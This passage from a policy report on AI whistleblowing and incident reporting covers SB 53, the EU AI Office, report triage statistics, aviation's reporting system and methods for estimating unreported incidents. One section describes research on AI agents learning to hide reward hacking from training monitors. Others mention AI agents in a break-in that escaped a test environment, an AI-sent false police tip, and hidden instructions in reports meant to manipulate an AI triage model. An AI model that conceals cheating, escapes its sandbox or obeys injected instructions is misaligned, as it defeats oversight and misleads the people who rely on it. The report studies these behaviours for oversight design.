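Protecting her shares is worth almost as much to her as a reward from the large penalty, and it helps even if the company has broken no law. A statute could forbid companies to cancel shares that an employee has already earned, and could treat the shares she would have earned later as lost pay. The employer would bear the cost, and only if it retaliated. This protection and the reward from a $50 million penalty would together leave her $100,000 better off on average for reporting.

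Foreign employees also risk their immigration status. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled staff, generally has 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to informants, particularly for people abroad who know about violations such as smuggled AI chips. But the government can issue at most 250 a year, and they are meant for witnesses to crime and terrorism. An engineer who reported a legal but dangerous model would benefit more from extra time to find work while officials looked into her complaint.

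A fixed award doesn't depend on a penalty, so it could reward a report about a danger that breaks no law. Britain's competition authority already pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. An AI agency could fund awards through a levy on large developers and pay them once it had confirmed that a report was accurate and important. The agency would have to judge importance, though, and its officials might be reluctant to pay for a warning about a disaster that never happened. A modest award would also do little to persuade a senior researcher who could lose millions by reporting.

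A legal defence fund helps employees earlier than any award would, while they are deciding what to copy, whom to tell and whether to sign a severance agreement. Spending $10,000 on each of 100 employees would cost $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million the engineer would receive if her report succeeded. The fund's trustees would need to be independent of rival companies and campaigners, or employers would dismiss every case it supported as a competitor's attack.

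Confidential advice is even cheaper. Beri and Baker propose a public body that would tell potential whistleblowers whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. Since the law usually protects only reasonable beliefs, a written opinion could later be valuable evidence that a whistleblower's belief was reasonable. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a private group that Koch helped found, already lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An adviser could also have told OpenAI's safety researchers which conversations with outsiders were risky, although only OpenAI could have told them which ones it allowed.

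Advice doesn't replace lost income, and insiders may not trust an adviser who works in the same office as the investigators. The advisers should therefore be separate from the investigators and have a legal right to keep conversations secret. California could add such an advice service, and protection for insiders' shares, without changing SB 53's penalties. A reward programme there would be worth its cost only if those penalties were many times larger.

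## Handling reports and estimating what they miss

Rewards and legal protection do little to encourage an insider to report if she expects officials to ignore her. The people who receive reports can change that expectation by handling them well, which requires finding the few serious reports among many trivial ones. They should also estimate how many incidents go unreported.

### From acknowledgement to reply

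If the engineer from the triage example sends her table of error rates to a public authority, she needs to know soon that it arrived and that she wrote to the right office. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports that the EU's AI Office has seven working days to confirm receipt and 14 to tell whistleblowers whether it can handle the case. It has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell them what it has done. California's SB 53 sets no deadline for officials to reply, although large developers must send monthly updates to employees who use their internal channels.

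The authority also has to protect the engineer's identity, and deleting her name is not enough. If officials ask the developer for only that table, her manager will guess who sent it, so they should ask for every error analysis from the past year. They should also store her name separately from her report, so that most people working on the case never see it. An inbox like the one in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets investigators question someone without knowing their name.

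Once officials have judged the report urgent, they have to investigate it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list questions that remained open after the Hugging Face break-in: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the break-in and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. For the triage software, officials would ask which hospitals run the faulty version and when the developer first saw the gap.

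Voluntary investigations can leave such questions unanswered. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face agents covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had already detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

An authority can act on a report before it finishes investigating. The authority could warn hospitals within days to ignore the ranking for patients who need an interpreter, and decide about penalties months later. It should then tell the engineer what it did. If it could not confirm her report, it should explain what evidence was missing, because she may be able to supply it.

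### Who receives AI reports

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, from developers and the public; large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Little: it has no clear power to make a company change anything |
| California's attorney general | Reports from covered employees and about violations | Evidence, by subpoena; penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, through a lawsuit |
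| EU AI Office | Anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer; complaints from people who give their names | Documents, access to models, safety measures and withdrawal from the market; fines |
| Company board | Employees' internal reports, often through management | Anything the company itself can do, including stopping a release |

Developers and the public can report incidents confidentially through a web portal run by California's Office of Emergency Services. Under SB 53, the office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The office can pass reports to other agencies, the governor or the federal government, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. LawAI says the attorney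 general has no clear mandate to intervene when something is dangerous but legal.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has powers beyond those in SB 53. He subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face break-in.

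The AI Office can do more without going to court. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model. But the European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice". Developers may talk more openly in these discussions, but an insider waiting for action may see little happening.

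The office also has no suitable form for a member of the public who discovers that a general-purpose model is dangerous. Its anonymous tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to anyone who gives a name, but it excludes complaints that a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models. Those complaints go through a third form, which is only for companies that build on another developer's model.

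A company's board has the most direct control and the least independence. It can stop a release the same afternoon it receives a report, but its members may have approved that release. It also can't warn people who use another company's model with the same flaw.

Many reports should go to agencies that already exist. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing regulators could deal with some of the harms a reporting system reveals, without new powers specific to AI. In the United States, the engineer's table would be more useful to the FDA than to an emergency office if the FDA regulates the software as a medical device.

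### A break-in below the threshold

According to Mission Local, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told California legislators on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's main reporting law for frontier AI. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the break-in, even though about 700 AI agents had taken part.

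Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why this might happen. Most types of critical safety incident require actual harm. The exception, a model's deception of its developer, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Officials can rarely tell whether the risk has increased that much until they investigate, and they may not hear about the incident unless the company has already decided that it qualifies.

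Arnold and Llerena would require reports about events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in a dangerous field or reveal a security failure. They would give companies more time to report many of these events. If a quick report would interfere with the emergency response, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. The broader requirement would produce more reports, many of them unimportant. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower rule, arguing that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

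That position would be reasonable if the state had another way to learn about such events. It learned about this one because Hugging Face noticed the attack and the two companies published what they knew.

### Sorting 1,000 reports

Suppose an authority receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are serious. A quick screening by its staff catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

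| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged reports (16%) are serious, even though the screen is right about 90% of the time. Serious reports are so rare that most flags come from the small share of non-serious reports that the screen gets wrong. An investigator who finds five false alarms in a row shouldn't conclude that the screen is broken.

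The screen still saves a lot of work. If a careful reading takes two hours, staff need 232 hours for the flagged reports instead of 2,000 for all of them. But the screen leaves two serious reports in the unflagged pile. Rereading a random tenth of that pile would find at least one of them only about 19% of the time, so the authority would have to combine several months of results to learn how much its screen misses.

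A more cautious screen might catch 99% of serious reports but wrongly flag 40% of the others. Staff would read about 412 reports and find nearly two more serious ones, each taking roughly 330 extra hours to find. That time is well spent if a serious report concerns a model that could kill hundreds of people, but hard to justify if it concerns a billing error. The authority should therefore use a more cautious screen for reports about possible deaths than for reports about lost money.

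Judging each report separately would also miss patterns. The nurse's report about the grey, sweating man describes one error that she corrected, so almost any screening process would rank it low. But ten similar reports from other hospitals, all about patients who needed an interpreter, would deserve an urgent investigation. Staff should group reports by product, version and type of error before deciding which to set aside.

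California has not yet decided much of this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts how to sort information about AI incidents as one of the early design choices that will shape for years how the state manages risks.

The SEC's experience shows how much staffing matters. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort its tips. At that staffing level, each person would have had 500 to 830 tips in fiscal 2024, or more than 200 excluding tips from the two senders who submitted the most. Many tips take only minutes to dismiss, but one about a complicated fraud can take weeks.

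### Reports written by AI

AI models let people write long, plausible reports with almost no effort, and software developers were early to receive worthless ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of the security reports his team had received that year looked like worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

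Suppose people use AI to send the authority 4,000 more reports, none of them serious. The same screen now flags 516 reports, of which still only 18 are serious. If staff have time to read 116 of them and choose at random, they will reach about four serious ones instead of 18. The extra reports do damage by taking up staff time, even if they fool no one.

Rejecting all AI-written reports would be a mistake. In September 2025 a security researcher sent Stenberg's team a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools, and it led to about 50 fixes. A nurse who speaks English as a second language may use a chatbot to write an accurate report. Some reports may also come from AI agents acting on their own, like the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

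It is better to ask for evidence that staff can check quickly. A report about a chatbot could include the exact input, the chatbot's version and how many attempts produced the bad answer, so that software could repeat the test before anyone reads the report. Staff could merge near-identical reports and limit how many they read from one sender each week. Charging a deposit would also deter people who send reports in bulk, but it would deter a frightened employee who doesn't want to leave a payment record.

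The authority can also use AI to sort reports. However, a sender can hide instructions in a report that tell the model to rank it as urgent or to give a rival's complaint low priority. Sending a whistleblower's report to a model that runs on the accused developer's computers could also expose her. Staff should therefore run the model on the authority's own computers and regularly test it with reports whose seriousness they already know.

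### How aviation forgives people who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn TWA's.

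The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the FAA kept paying for the programme.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They give their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report, sometimes call with questions, then remove identifying details and return the strip with a date stamp as proof of filing. They add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked taxiway. The system is confidential rather than anonymous, since NASA briefly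 knows who filed the report.

The FAA offers limited immunity in return. If it later discovers the violation by other means, it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence, provided that she meets these conditions:

- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly.
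- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA can still put the violation on her record. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so nobody can use the system to escape responsibility for a crash.

NASA's reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Its effect on safety is harder to measure. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but airlines have also introduced better engines, training and devices that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft, and researchers can't compare American aviation with a version that lacked the system. The best evidence that the system is useful comes from individual hazards that officials corrected after a report, though those cases don't show how many lives it has saved.

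The AI industry could easily copy the independent recipient and the removal of names. The immunity is harder to copy because most AI engineers have no licence to lose and instead fear dismissal, which a government agency cannot waive. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have more reason to report a hazard than engineers whose mistakes hurt strangers.

### When penalties teach a model to hide

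Aviation lowers the penalty for people who report their own mistakes. Hochberg examines what can happen when developers instead penalise AI models whenever they detect misbehaviour. A developer might use one AI model to monitor another during training and withhold the reward whenever the monitor catches cheating. The trained model may then stop cheating or learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

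In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks, some of which cannot be solved honestly. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly or report that the task is impossible. Success earns a reward of 1. Cheating openly reduces the agent's net reward slightly, and cheating secretly reduces it a little more, but the monitor catches open cheating more often than secret cheating. Over time, training favours whichever behaviour earns the highest net reward.

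For example, say that cheating costs 0.05 and hiding it another 0.05, and that the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but 20% of hidden cheating. These are the average payoffs on a task the agent knows is impossible:

| Action | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheating secretly | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, the agent learns to cheat openly and the monitor flags 90% of its attempts at these tasks, but afterwards it learns to cheat secretly and the monitor flags 20%. The developer sees flags fall by more than three quarters, although the agent still cheats on every attempt. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of secret cheating to make it less rewarding than giving up.

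The penalty does deter secret cheating on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. If doing the work honestly lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, it still gets 0.8 on a solvable task, which is more than it gets by cheating secretly. With these numbers, the agent prefers to cheat secretly once it thinks a task has more than a 12.5% chance of being impossible.

Hochberg considers two better responses. The developer can repair the test so that cheating earns no reward even when undetected, or reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. With the second response, the developer also checks some of the reports so that the agent does not give up on tasks it could solve. This response resembles aviation's bargain because it rewards honesty more than hiding.

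The model's conclusions follow from its payoffs, but real training may not fit its assumptions that detection rates are fixed and that the drawbacks of cheating and hiding affect training. The model also includes only one agent, while the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs, in which programming models could pass a visible test while failing hidden ones. Large failures of this kind occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. Stronger penalties were associated with better behaviour, and the data don't show that penalties increase concealment.

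The same runs show that a clean result from a monitor is weak evidence. Hochberg kept only the 67 runs that scored low on two measures of deception. In 33 of them, the model's pass rate was still more than 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on all the tests.

Anyone who receives an incident report should therefore ask how the developer fixed the problem. Hochberg wants such reports to state whether the developer penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether a separate monitor, never used in training, confirmed that the fix worked. If an agent secretly cheats on 10% of tasks, a training monitor that catches 20% of the cheating flags 2% of tasks, while a separate monitor that catches 60% flags 6%. If the cheating had stopped, neither would flag anything, assuming no false alarms. This check fails if the agent has learned to evade both monitors.

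### Should developers get immunity too?

A company deciding whether to report an incident faces a calculation similar to the one in Hochberg's model, although that model is about training AI and doesn't show that fines make companies hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs the company $10 million in fines and lawsuits, and an incident it hides has a 20% chance of coming out. On average, the company loses less by reporting only if the total cost of being caught hiding is more than $50 million. If reporting cost nothing, even a small penalty for hiding would make reporting the less expensive choice.

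SB 53 imposes no penalty for having an incident, but a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report one. It is right to penalize the failure to report rather than the incident, but the penalty is too small if a report is likely to lead to an expensive lawsuit. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, although no state law clearly required it to, and then faced a subpoena and a lawsuit from California, so another developer might publish less.

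Critics of immunity can reply that OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public, and that companies would take less care to prevent incidents if they could escape penalties by filing a report. Aviation's conditions partly address this second objection. Immunity could be limited to prompt reports of accidental events that caused no serious harm, and it could protect companies only from fines, so victims could still sue. A near miss in a test environment would qualify, but an attack on another company probably wouldn't.

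### How many incidents two sources miss

Even a well-run channel records only the incidents people report. Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all, and the same method works for estimating the total number of incidents.

Suppose hospital staff report 60 incidents involving an AI system in a year, and a review of insurance claims finds 40. An analyst compares dates and patients and finds that 12 incidents are in both sets, so the claims review found 20% of the incidents that staff reported. If it also found 20% of all incidents, the total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. The two sources together found 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), which would leave about 112 that neither found.

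This estimate assumes that an incident's presence in one source doesn't make it more or less likely to be in the other. But a patient's death is more likely than a short delay to produce both a staff report and a claim. The sources therefore overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate is too low.

Here is a case in which the true total is 400, twice the estimate:

| | Total | Staff report | Claims review finds | Expected in both |
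|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious incidents | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) | 9.6 |
| Subtle incidents | 360 | 36 (10%) | 24 (7%) | 2.4 |
| All incidents | 400 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The analyst sees the same 60, 40 and 12 as before and estimates that 112 incidents are unseen, when the true number is 312. Most of the overlap comes from the 40 obvious incidents, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are.

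Separate estimates for obvious and subtle incidents would fix this, if the analyst could tell the two kinds apart. But the estimate for subtle incidents would depend on the two or three cases that both sources found, and one case more or less would change it a lot. A third source, such as a random review of patient records, helps more because it lets the analyst check whether the first two tend to find the same incidents.

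Errors can also make the estimate too high. If the records don't name the software, the analyst may miss four of the 12 matches. The formula then gives 60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300. The estimate is also too high when incidents in one source are less likely to appear in the other, for instance if a hospital discourages staff from writing reports once a patient has hired a lawyer.

The method also can't count incidents that neither source could ever find. If the only trace of an event is in the developer's own logs, more reports from hospital staff will not reveal it. Sources usually find the same obvious cases, and when they do, the result is best treated as a minimum.

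### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

An earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who exposed known frauds. Their *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) estimates how many frauds stay hidden, using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Investors, journalists and regulators were also suspicious of these companies. Frauds that began before the collapse were therefore more likely to come out at Andersen's former clients than at other companies.

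To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people discover fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of similar companies. If both groups were equally dishonest beforehand, normal scrutiny finds a third (3 ÷ 9) of the fraud that intense scrutiny finds. If intense scrutiny also missed some fraud, normal scrutiny finds less than a third of the total.

Dyck and colleagues' actual estimate was also that about a third of frauds are detected. They calculated that in an average year about 10% of large listed American companies were committing securities fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The percentages in their earlier study, such as the 17% of detected frauds that employees exposed, may therefore describe only about a third of the frauds that happened.

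The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, some of the difference would come from their conduct rather than the extra scrutiny, and normal detection would catch more than a third of frauds. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups' records from before the collapse and found no sign of this, but such comparisons can include only detected frauds.

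A similar burst of attention followed the Hugging Face break-in, when people looked for other AI agents and companies disclosed more incidents. Nobody can estimate a detection rate from this, because no comparable group of developers escaped the attention.

An AI regulator could set up this comparison by randomly choosing 20 of 100 hospitals that use the triage software and having doctors examine their past records in detail. If the doctors found 2.5 serious errors per hospital (50 in total), while the other 80 hospitals had reported 0.25 per hospital (20 in total) over the same period, ordinary reporting would be catching at most about 10% of serious errors. Because the 20 hospitals were chosen at random, they are unlikely to have been much worse than the others to begin with. Intensive searches of this kind showed how few drug reactions doctors report.

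### How to tell whether a channel works

The number of reports is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them people report. If an AI system causes 1,000 incidents in one year and people report 10% of them, there are 100 reports. If better software then halves the incidents to 500 and a new hotline raises the reporting rate to 30%, reports rise by half, to 150, even though the system is safer.

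Recorded errors by American air traffic controllers rose by 53% between fiscal 2009 and 2010, after the FAA introduced a confidential reporting programme for them. The agency said the main cause was more reporting. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was not convinced, because errors had also risen by 39% at centres where computers had been detecting them automatically for years. Those automatic counts didn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, so they could be used to test the FAA's explanation.

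These measures are more useful than a count:

| Measure | How to get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents reported | Intensive review of a random sample of deployments | How much the channel misses |
| Share of serious reports that the screen catches | Realistic test reports, mixed in without the staff's knowledge | Whether sorting works |
| Time from the event to the report, and from the report to action | Dates in the case files | Where delays occur |
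| Share of confirmed faults that return after a fix | Independent tests some months later | Whether the fix removed the cause |
| Share of reporters who suffered retaliation, and who would report again | Confidential survey a year later | Whether people can trust the channel |

Each measure needs enough cases to be precise. If staff correctly flag 45 of 50 test reports, their true success rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. People can also learn to satisfy a measure without doing better work. An office judged mainly on speed will close difficult cases early, so its managers should also check how many closed cases turn out to have been serious.

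From 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general to publish a similar summary of covered employees' reports. A low number in either could mean that companies are careful, that the threshold is too high or that people are not reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. The Office of Emergency Services could make its summary more informative by adding how many public reports it left unread, how many incidents it judged below the threshold, and how many incidents it first learned about from the news.
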